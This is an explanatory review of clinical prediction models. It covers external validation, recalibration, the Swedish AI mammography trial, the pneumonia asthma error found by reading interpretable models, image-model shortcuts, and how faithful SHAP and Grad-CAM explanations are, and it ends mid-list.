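In the table's AUCs, a high score at any time before sepsis sets in counts in the model's favor. A nurse who sees a new score every 15 minutes needs to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon, which is harder to predict. For sepsis within the next four hours, the AUCs were 0.75 to 0.86, and it took 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

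The results may be biased in favour of the new version, because its alerts could have led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis depends on those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so the effect was probably small. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, but more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

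### Do simple models travel better?

A simple, interpretable model could plausibly transfer better to a new hospital than a complex one. A scorecard with six familiar items cannot learn how one hospital's scanner alters images, and it has few parameters that could fit other local quirks. But a short formula depends just as much on the disease rate where it was developed, and it may require a test that another hospital seldom orders.

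Freitas da Cruz (2021) makes the most direct comparison in *Standardizing Clinical Predictive Modeling*, a dissertation on predicting acute kidney injury after heart surgery. Freitas da Cruz developed the models on 6,782 admissions to a Boston hospital (10% with kidney injury) and tested them on 14,191 admissions to the German Heart Center in Berlin (38%) and 25,799 to Mount Sinai (4.5%). Each model was first applied unchanged and then retrained on local patients. The table gives AUCs.

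| Model | Boston | Berlin, unchanged | Berlin, retrained | Mount Sinai, unchanged | Mount Sinai, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Decision tree | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

All the models, including the simpler regression, performed much worse at Mount Sinai and in Berlin than in Boston. The random forest held up best at both hospitals. The boosted trees had tied with it in Boston but did worse than chance at Mount Sinai, where they flagged nearly every patient at the usual cut-off. The regression caught almost none of the cases in Berlin, where more than a third of patients had kidney injury. It was also not very interpretable, since it used up to 103 features, and it included no nonlinear effects.

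Smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. In the study of long hospital stays among older patients, XGBoost's lead of 0.010 over regression in internal validation disappeared on external patients. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022) reports results for a full and a simplified version of a model for Dutch primary care. On 440 patients at a teaching hospital, the concordance index was 0.84 for the full version and 0.80 for the simplified one. Both underestimated the risk, with 1.5 and 1.4 times as many cases as predicted, respectively.

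Ebrahim compared regression with pretrained networks on real patients whose outcome rates differed from those in the development data. Regression's predicted risks were closer to the observed risks than TabPFN-3.5's by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, and closer than TabICLv2's by 0.9 to 2.4 points. These differences are small compared with the errors, which were 12 to 22 points for all of these models. For death within 14 days of a stroke, where the rate did not differ, TabPFN-3.5 was 2.4 points better than regression when both were developed on 200 patients, and the two were level at 3,000 patients.

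The evidence here does not support a general rule that interpretable models transfer better. How well a model transfers seems to depend more on the hospitals' data and the disease rate than on the type of model, but there are too few direct comparisons to draw a firmer conclusion.

### Using explanations to find out why a model failed

Freitas da Cruz also tried to explain the losses by identifying which features the boosted trees relied on and then checking whether the new hospitals recorded them in the same way. Four post hoc methods ranked the features: a regression trained to imitate the whole model, LIME for individual patients, the trees' own importance scores, and Shapley values.

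In Boston, the rankings featured urea and creatinine, two blood measures of kidney function, often from one, two and three days before surgery. They also featured the Elixhauser score, which sums up a patient's other illnesses. Doctors in Berlin explained that their surgical patients usually arrive shortly before the operation, so earlier results rarely exist. Urea from three days before surgery was missing for 85% of Berlin patients. Elixhauser scores were also much lower there, as expected at a hospital that treats only heart disease. Freitas da Cruz proposed replacing the Elixhauser score with the separate illnesses and keeping only the blood results available at admission.

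Missing blood results are a sensible but incomplete explanation for the boosted trees' failure in Berlin. The urea result was already missing for 73.5% of the Boston patients, so the difference between the two sites is smaller than it first appears. Missing blood results also can't explain why the boosted trees failed far worse at Mount Sinai, where only 61% of patients lacked a urea result.

The methods also gave different results. On a scale up to 1, the imitation model gave peripheral vascular disease an importance of 0.69 in Berlin, while the other two methods applied there gave it 0.10 and 0.16. Freitas da Cruz acknowledges that such rankings only suggest hypotheses, which someone has to test by changing the model.

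Doctors who knew when their patients were admitted supplied the decisive fact. A readable model can prompt doctors to raise such facts earlier. If a scorecard has a row for urea three days before surgery, a Berlin surgeon can object before anyone installs it. With the boosted trees, the same question came up only after a failed validation and the use of four explanation methods. A list of required inputs would also have helped, although it wouldn't show how heavily the model depends on each one.

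### Recalibration as a repair

When a model still ranks patients well but its risks are wrong, the hospital can correct them by re-estimating two numbers, as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX. The steps of this logistic recalibration are:

1. Run the unchanged model on a few hundred local patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Convert each predicted risk p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on this one number, which gives an intercept a and a slope b.
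4. For each new patient, compute a + b × (old log-odds) and convert the result back to a risk.

Ebrahim's sepsis models were developed on data in which 4.9% of patients had the outcome, but the rate in the new population was 19%. The predicted log-odds were too low by roughly 1.2 to 1.5. Recalibrating with an intercept of a = 1.2 and a slope of b = 1 multiplies the odds by 3.3, which raises a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 27%.

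With 500 local patients, this repair cut the average error on the sepsis data from 12–14 percentage points to about 3. A statistical test still detected misfit in at least 37% of samples for every outcome.

Recalibrating on a smaller sample can make a model's predicted risks less accurate. In a simulation with 500 development patients and no change of population, recalibrating TabPFN-3.5 on 100 patients raised its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 points. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can follow any rising curve, did worst. Recalibrating on even 500 local patients increased the error when the model had already been developed on 3,000 patients from the same population. A hospital should therefore recalibrate only when its patients differ from the development patients or the development sample was small.

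Recalibration can't raise the AUC because it doesn't change how a model ranks patients. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) reports results for an XGBoost model for intensive-care patients after heart surgery. For kidney injury, the AUC was 0.659 internally and 0.764 at the external site, but the model overestimated the risk there because the condition was rarer, a problem that recalibration can address. For altered consciousness, the AUC fell from 0.951 internally to 0.679 externally, and only a new or retrained model could restore the ranking.

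Retraining can leave the opposite problem. After Freitas da Cruz retrained the random forest at Mount Sinai, it had the highest AUC there, 0.84, but it overestimated risk for low-risk patients. At most thresholds between about 12% and 80%, its net benefit was negative, so acting on its predictions would have been worse than treating nobody. A sigmoid correction like the one above improved its calibration.

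Interpretability makes little difference to recalibration, which needs only predictions and outcomes. For a scorecard, the hospital replaces the table that converts points into risks and leaves the scoring rows unchanged. For a neural network, it adds one line of code to adjust the output.

### The Swedish mammography trial

External validation doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors have the predictions, and Wong and colleagues note that their sepsis study was not designed to measure deaths. A randomised trial can test whether patients benefit even if nobody understands how the model works, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works before chemists know its mechanism.

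Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind on a diagnostic black box, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a commercial AI program determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them detect cancers.

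The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in that number.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
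| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. The 95% confidence interval was 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its standard, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031). There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though these comparisons were only descriptive.

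The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Combined with the sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Most of the rise in sensitivity thus came from the roughly 75 extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

Finding a cancer helps a woman only if it would have harmed her and earlier treatment works better. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening with no worse outcome, or might never have caused harm. However, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are more likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds and deaths from breast cancer would show whether the extra detection helps, but the trial has not yet measured either.

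The trial showed that Swedish radiologists using this program in this way found more cancers with no more false alarms and had less reading to do. The result reflects the whole arrangement, including how radiologists reacted when the program sent them a mammogram or marked a suspicious area, which a test on held-out stored images can't measure. But the trial had no arm with an interpretable model, so it can't show that the black box was necessary.

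It also does not show what would happen outside Sweden. Sweden invites most women to screening every 18 months to two years and normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In a country where only one radiologist does, the program would replace a different kind of care, and the women and the X-ray machines would differ too.

The software also changes. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial tested Transpara 1.7.0. A later version might be better, but it might also send different women to a single reader, and its users can't read the new model to see what has changed. Updates can be extensive, and the second version of Epic's sepsis model shares little with the first beyond its purpose and name. A hospital could run both versions of a screening program on the same stored mammograms and count how many women would get a different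 reading. If few would, the trial's result probably still applies, but if many would, the hospital needs new evidence on how many cancers the new version misses.

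## Case reports: errors found by reading a model's logic

Held-out splits, external validation and recalibration all compare a model's predictions with patients' outcomes. Those outcomes depend partly on how doctors treated the patients, so these tests can all miss a dangerous error. The best-known example comes from pneumonia models built in the 1990s.

### The neural network that nobody used

A US project called Cost-Effective HealthCare wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's researchers tried many methods, and that on one of its two data sets a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team judged the network too risky for patients and used the regression instead.

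*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the other methods, a program that learns if-then rules. A typical rule was that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. From one data set, the program also learned a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could delete the rule.

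The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against this because the network might have had other errors that they had no way of finding. Caruana and colleagues give the example that if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and did well, the network's predictions might lead doctors to send them home. The logistic regression had the asthma fault too, but the team could correct it by changing the sign of one weight.

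Researchers could easily have checked the network for this fault by switching "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. But that check requires someone to suspect asthma first, and reading the rules helped because nobody had suspected it.

The network's lead over the regression was also less impressive than it sounds. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching figures for 686 test patients, 79 of whom died, had a severe complication or went into intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. Its table gives AUCs for models trained on different numbers of patients.

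| Training patients | Logistic regression | Rule learner | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| 1,200 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.866 |
| 1,601 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.863 |

The regression did worse with more data, which suggests a problem with the fitting. Cooper and colleagues suspect the way they selected its variables, and they had also changed some of the software's settings between runs. With all 1,601 patients, the rule learner needed only 35 rules to come within 0.012 of the network's AUC, so a hospital that wanted a readable model would have given up far less than 0.09. By the usual approximation, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03.

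The project's other data set was larger, with 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on it by the death rate among patients each method predicted would survive. The methods' rates were always within one percentage point of one another.

### Why the test set rewarded the error

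The asthma rule described the data correctly. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, but its data recorded outcomes after admission.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 would die if they stayed at home. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk will be perfectly calibrated on a held-out split, because the test patients also went to intensive care. If it predicts 20% instead, it will look badly wrong, although a doctor who is considering sending a patient home needs that figure. Cross-validation can't reveal this error, and neither can external validation if the other hospital also sends asthmatics to intensive care.

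All 14,199 patients in the data were inpatients, so Cooper and colleagues stated in their 1997 study that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would remove the need for it, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would be treated at home.

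The 2005 study did include outpatients, but it needed a similar assumption to estimate the network's benefits. At the chosen threshold, the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of those had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, and five of those also had a bad outcome. Across emergency departments nationally, the reduction in admissions would save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. However, 132 of the 394 patients had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done without it, so an error like the asthma rule would be hidden among them.

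### The 2015 re-analysis

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of interpretable model. They used the original split of about 70:30, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Each patient had 46 features, such as age, asthma, temperature and the results of blood tests. Their model is a generalized additive model with a few extra terms for pairs of features:

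ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

p is the probability of death and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two features, which a doctor can view as a heat map. The program first fits the curves, then ranks all 1,035 pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. The model keeps ten pairs, a number chosen by cross-validation, so it has 56 graphs.

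Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The table gives the AUCs for both tasks.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
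| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC on pneumonia. The test set included 451 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.012 and the order of the top few models could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the interpretable model was less accurate. Part of its advantage over the regression came from fitting curves to age and other continuous features, which doctors had divided into bands for the regression. When the additive model had to use the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

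### Reading and editing the asthma curve

Each graph shows how much a feature raises or lowers the log-odds of death, so a doctor can add up a patient's risk by hand. The baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and average values for everything else, has a total of at least about −0.85, which is a risk of at least about 30%.

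Asthma has only two values, so its graph is just two levels, and the level for patients with asthma is below zero. Suppose that it is −0.3. (This number is also invented.) An asthmatic patient who is otherwise average then has a total of −2.5 and a risk of 7.6%, compared with 10% for the average patient. A doctor who sees this can correct it as follows:

1. She asks why asthma should lower the risk, and learns from colleagues that these patients usually went to intensive care.
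2. She sets the graph to zero, which raises the patient's risk to 10%, or redraws it at a level that she believes. At +0.3, the risk would be 13%.
3. She looks at the graphs of related features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, in case they contain some of the same pattern.

Every graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the overall level of predicted risk. The new level in step 2 has to be chosen by judgement, because the data contain no information about asthmatics who stayed at home.

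In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advised keeping a suspect feature such as asthma during training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing the feature's graph afterwards. If asthma is left out of training, related features can take over part of its effect, which makes the error harder to see.

The edited model will probably do worse on the original test set. Asthmatic patients in that set died less often, so a model that raises their predicted risk will rank some survivors as higher risk than patients who died. A team that picks whichever version scores higher on the held-out patients would therefore tend to restore the asthma error. The AUCs in the table are for the models before editing. Whether the model needs editing depends on its purpose. As Caruana points out in the talk, the original version is correct for a health insurer,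 which wants to predict what will happen under the usual care.

### Chest pain, heart rate and missing tests

Other graphs showed, surprisingly, that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, these patients may seek help sooner and get more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating both before anyone edits the graphs.

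The heart-rate graph was high at very low and very high heart rates, with no usable information in between. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of the patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and missing results as 0. This was already in a footnote to a table in the 1997 study, but the 2015 team learned of it from the odd shape of the curve.

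The model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was recorded as 0. This was probably because 0 meant the test had not been done, and doctors tend not to order it for people who look well. Missing values were similarly informative in the kidney records that Yang and Zhao re-analysed.

Some oddities are harder to interpret. Predicted risk rose abruptly at about 67 and 86 years of age and appeared to fall after 100. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and the second might reflect doctors treating very old patients differently. Caruana and colleagues considered the fall after 100 probably spurious because so few patients were that old, but they mentioned that some people may be genetically suited to reaching old age. In the later talk, Caruana corrected the fall by preventing the curve from falling with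 age.

Lengerich, Caruana, Nunnally and colleagues (2025) used additive models to audit medical treatment, in work summarised in *Hidden Risk from Round Numbers in Clinical Decisions*. They looked for sudden changes in mortality near round numbers in four sets of patient records. If doctors start a treatment when a blood value reaches a round number, patients just below the cut-off may do worse than slightly sicker patients just above it. An additive model shows this as a step in the curve for that blood value, whereas a straight-line formula would average it out and a black box could reproduce it without anyone noticing. The finding is useful to doctors even if they never use the model, because it suggests that they should treat patients with moderately abnormal values earlier.

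### Shortcuts in medical images

Image networks have no readable curves for individual features such as asthma, so researchers look for faults with other tools. Zech and colleagues trained networks that could recognise the hospital from an X-ray, and researchers built many more models with the same weakness during the COVID-19 pandemic.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers had typically taken images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, so a network could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and a generative network that altered an X-ray until the classifier changed its answer. The regions that affected the answer often lay outside the lungs and included the letters that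 technicians put on the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

These networks were less accurate at new hospitals, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that external tests don't reliably expose shortcuts. Suppose that hospitals everywhere tend to X-ray their sickest COVID-19 patients in bed with a portable machine. A network that recognises bedside images would then do fairly well at all of those hospitals, but would fail on patients with early disease who walk into the clinic. As with the asthma problem, the new test set can share the old one's flaw.

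Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, studied a network already on the market for recognising melanoma. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around suspicious moles with a violet surgical marker. The researchers ran the network on images of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without such markings. The network classified 90 of the 107 harmless moles (84%) as harmless without ink, but only 49 (46%) with ink. When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink, it classified 104 (97%) as harmless.

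Comparing the same moles with only the ink and cropping changed gives stronger evidence than a heat map alone. Heat maps also pointed to the ink, but the comparison shows how much harm it did, with 41 more false alarms among 107 harmless moles. The result also gave the clinic a reason to photograph moles before marking them. But a matched experiment can only test for shortcuts that somebody already suspects.

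In a later audit, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (online 2023, journal issue 2025), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from lesions resembling it. A generative model produced pairs of nearly identical pictures to which a classifier gave different answers, and dermatologists described the differences. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, and partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The dermatologists could identify these faults without having to suspect them in advance, but only if the generative model changed the relevant features.

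Faults that a network learns from images are also harder to repair. Developers cannot remove the influence of ink by setting one weight to zero, because the information is spread over many weights in the network. They have to crop the images, collect better ones, or retrain the network and then audit it again.

### How well doctors read additive models

These cases prove that inspection can find serious errors that raise a model's score on a test set. They are weak evidence of how often it does, because inspections that find nothing are rarely published. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every machine-learning model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He has looked at many such models, but he is a leading advocate of interpretable models, and his figure is an estimate rather than a count.

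In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues showed twelve clinicians eight graphs from a model trained on a clinical task and asked them to judge statements about each graph as true or false. Of the 360 answers, 83% were correct, and the clinicians typically said they were certain they had understood the graphs. They had more trouble with the more complicated graphs.

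A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so 83% correct is the score to expect if the clinicians knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. That is encouraging for a first encounter with an unfamiliar kind of graph, but their certainty is a concern, because a doctor who confidently misreads a curve won't ask for help. The study measured only whether clinicians understood what a graph showed. To catch the asthma error, a doctor must also realise that the pattern is wrong for the decision at hand.

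In a second study, *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann and colleagues had a team of physicians inspect every graph in an additive model built from the records of 15,589 intensive care stays and remove those they found problematic. The final model used 67 features and had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.665 for boosted trees, a black-box model. The edited model therefore performed at least as well as the black box, though both AUCs are low. But nobody knew which graphs were wrong, so we can't tell from the study how many errors the physicians missed or how many sound graphs they removed.

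People experienced with the software can still inspect a model badly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using additive models and Shapley values to examine a model, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. The participants were not doctors and the task was not medical, but data scientists are usually the first to see a hospital's model.

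Larger models are even harder to inspect. The readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built had more than 4,000 terms. They sorted the terms by how much each added to a patient's risk and showed only the top six for each of three patients. This helps a doctor understand a prediction, but it is a poor way to find errors that affect a rare group or that wrongly lower a patient's risk. An asthma term with a negative value, for example, would be at the bottom of the list.

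To measure properly how well inspection works, researchers could simulate patients with known true risks, plant errors in the graphs of some models but not others, and count how many errors doctors find and how many correct curves they change.

### Was the asthma pattern partly true?

Even the most famous correction is open to question. If intensive care were the whole explanation, asthmatics should lose their advantage among patients who are all in intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared intensive-care patients with and without asthma, all of whom had severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 27 of 125 patients with stable asthma had died (21.6%), compared with 801 of 2,327 without asthma (34.4%). Six of the 17 patients having an asthma attack had also died (35.3%), but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

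Other inpatient studies have also linked asthma to lower mortality. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that hospitalised patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of dying. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* describes a study of US patients admitted with pneumonia and other infections. The researchers had suspected that the overactive immune response in asthma might strengthen the body's defences.

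Studies of asthma and pneumonia don't all agree. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (2014), Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues followed 4,079 patients, 139 of whom had asthma, and found similar mortality in both groups. But the patients with asthma were on average nine years younger, and younger patients usually do better, so at any given age asthma may have slightly worsened outcomes.

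None of these studies shows what a doctor should do with the graph. They mostly describe hospital patients, and hospitals may admit asthmatics with infections too mild to get other people admitted, which would make asthma look protective even if it isn't. But a biological benefit would produce the same pattern, so a doctor who redraws the graph to raise the risk may be partly replacing a real effect with a belief from her training.

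The edit is still defensible, because one possible mistake is worse than the other. If asthma really is protective, setting the graph to zero sends some patients to hospital unnecessarily, but if it isn't, leaving the graph alone could send home people who then die. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed testing whether a corrected model helps by giving the decision aid to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this general kind, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being.

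## Experiments on explanations and the clinicians who use them

Doctors could spot and delete the asthma rule because they could read it. A hospital that uses boosted trees or a neural network has no rules to read, but it can add a post hoc explanation, such as a list of feature contributions or a heat map. This would let the hospital keep its most accurate model while its doctors check the reasoning, but only if the explanation matches what the model computes and clinicians who see it make better decisions than clinicians who see only the prediction.

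### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is the usual method for models of patient records. It calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide winnings among players who earned them together. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, describe them as a fair way to share credit for an outcome. For one patient, the steps are:

1. Start from the model's average prediction over a reference group of patients.
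2. Put the features in some order, reveal the patient's values one at a time, and record how much each one changes the prediction.
3. Do this for every possible order and average the changes for each feature.

With two features there are only two orders, so the share of feature 1 is

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)],

where v is the average prediction when the program knows only the features in brackets. In the example with fever and tenderness, this gave fever ½(20 − 10) + ½(60 − 30) = 20 points. Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so programs sample some of them or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

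The difficulty is that v(1) can be calculated in more than one way. A model needs a value for every feature, so the program has to fill in the ones treated as unknown. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for patients with high creatinine and 10% for everyone else, and ignores urea. Half the patients have high creatinine, and the same half have high urea. The average prediction is 20%, so for a patient with high values of both, there are 10 extra percentage points to divide between the two features.

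| Where the filled-in values come from | Creatinine's share | Urea's share |
|---|---|---|
| Any patient | 10 | 0 |
| Patients who match on the known feature | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, everyone with high urea also has high creatinine, so the prediction rises to 30% whichever feature comes first. This row describes what one can infer from the patient data, but a doctor who reads it will wrongly conclude that the model uses urea. The first row matches the model, but to calculate it the program has to invent patients with high urea and normal creatinine. No such patients exist in these data, and a flexible model can give strange answers for them.

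### How a heat map is made

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. The most common method, used in 20 of them, was Grad-CAM. It works like this:

1. The last convolutional layer of the network holds many small grids. Each grid records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image.
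2. For each grid, the program calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the grid's values rose slightly. This gives the grid a weight.
3. The program multiplies every grid by its weight, adds them up, and replaces negative totals with zero.
4. It stretches the result over the image and colours it.

Suppose there are two grids, each with two rows and two columns. Grid A has a weight of 0.5 and the values 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Grid B has a weight of −0.4 and the values 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The weighted sums are 1.5 and −0.8 in the top row and 0.5 and −0.4 in the bottom row. After step 3, only 1.5 and 0.5 are left, so the map is bright at the upper left, faint at the lower left and blank on the right. The map does not show that grid B lowered the score.

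Real grids are often only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, so the colours can't outline a small lesion. They also show where the network found its evidence, but not what that evidence was. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the coloured area will assume that the network used it, but can't be sure. The network may instead have used a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area.

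### Do explanations match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking heat maps by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the map looks the same, it can't be showing what the trained network learned. Grad-CAM passed, though passing only shows that a map depends on the network in some way. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels, produced much the same map after the randomisation because it mostly picks out edges in the image. Two of the 51 imaging studies still used it.

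Another approach is to compare heat maps with radiologists' markings. Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They tested seven common methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located disease less accurately than radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from its coarse grid.

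If a heat map agrees poorly with the radiologists, the method may have misrepresented what the network relied on, or the network may have relied on the wrong part of the image. When COVID-19 networks relied on the letters at the edge of an X-ray, a map that highlighted the lungs would have agreed with a radiologist but misrepresented the network. The comparison therefore tests how useful heat maps are for pointing to disease, and only indirectly tests how faithful they are to the network.

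Chanda and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly, by scrambling the pixels that Grad-CAM had marked as important and recording how much the network's score changed. If the score barely changes, the pixels didn't matter much. But a scrambled patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change for that reason alone.

Researchers can change one feature in a patient record and check whether the prediction responds as the explanation implies. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied this method to data on house prices and wine quality. For each data set they trained 85 models and kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine quality. The table shows how often SHAP failed three of their tests.

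| Failure | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moved the prediction no more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 26% |
| Changing a supposedly irrelevant feature clearly moved the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 28% |
| The effects of the top two features were out of proportion to their SHAP values | 51% | 70% |

LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, did about as well as SHAP or somewhat better. SHAP ranked features far better than chance, but the sizes of its values poorly predicted what would happen if a feature changed. Some of these failures are likely to come from misreading the values rather than from faults in the calculation. A SHAP value compares a patient with the average. If her blood pressure is exactly average, its SHAP value is typically close to zero, even if a small rise would increase her predicted risk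 a lot. A doctor who sees that value could easily conclude that blood pressure doesn't matter.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can also have different explanations, much as equally accurate scorecards in a Rashomon set can have different rows. In Spieker and colleagues' data, SHAP ranked different features first for the two models in a pair in 10% to 12% of cases. In about 70% of those cases, at least one model was no more sensitive than the other to the feature SHAP had ranked first for it, so the difference came from the explanation method and not from the models' behaviour. A doctor can't tell this from the list of features.

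SHAP explanations also depend on the amount of training data. Poiret and colleagues took five public data sets, including the Framingham heart study and a diabetes data set of 768 patients, and compared the SHAP values of the three best models for each as the training data grew. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 records and gradually converged as records were added. By this standard, a SHAP ranking from a study as small as the one of 60 glioblastoma patients would be little evidence about the disease.

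Markus, Kors and colleagues, in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, used hospital records and found that different methods of measuring importance gave different explanations, and that the models themselves were unstable. When the researchers refitted a model, different variables could enter it, and a coefficient could even change sign. Readable models can be unstable too, but a scorecard's rows always describe that scorecard accurately, whereas a list of SHAP values may misdescribe the model it is meant to explain.

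### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued in 2017 that researchers can test interpretability at three levels, which become more expensive and more informative:

- **On a proxy, without people.** Researchers count a scorecard's rows, or scramble the pixels under a heat map and see whether the score moves.
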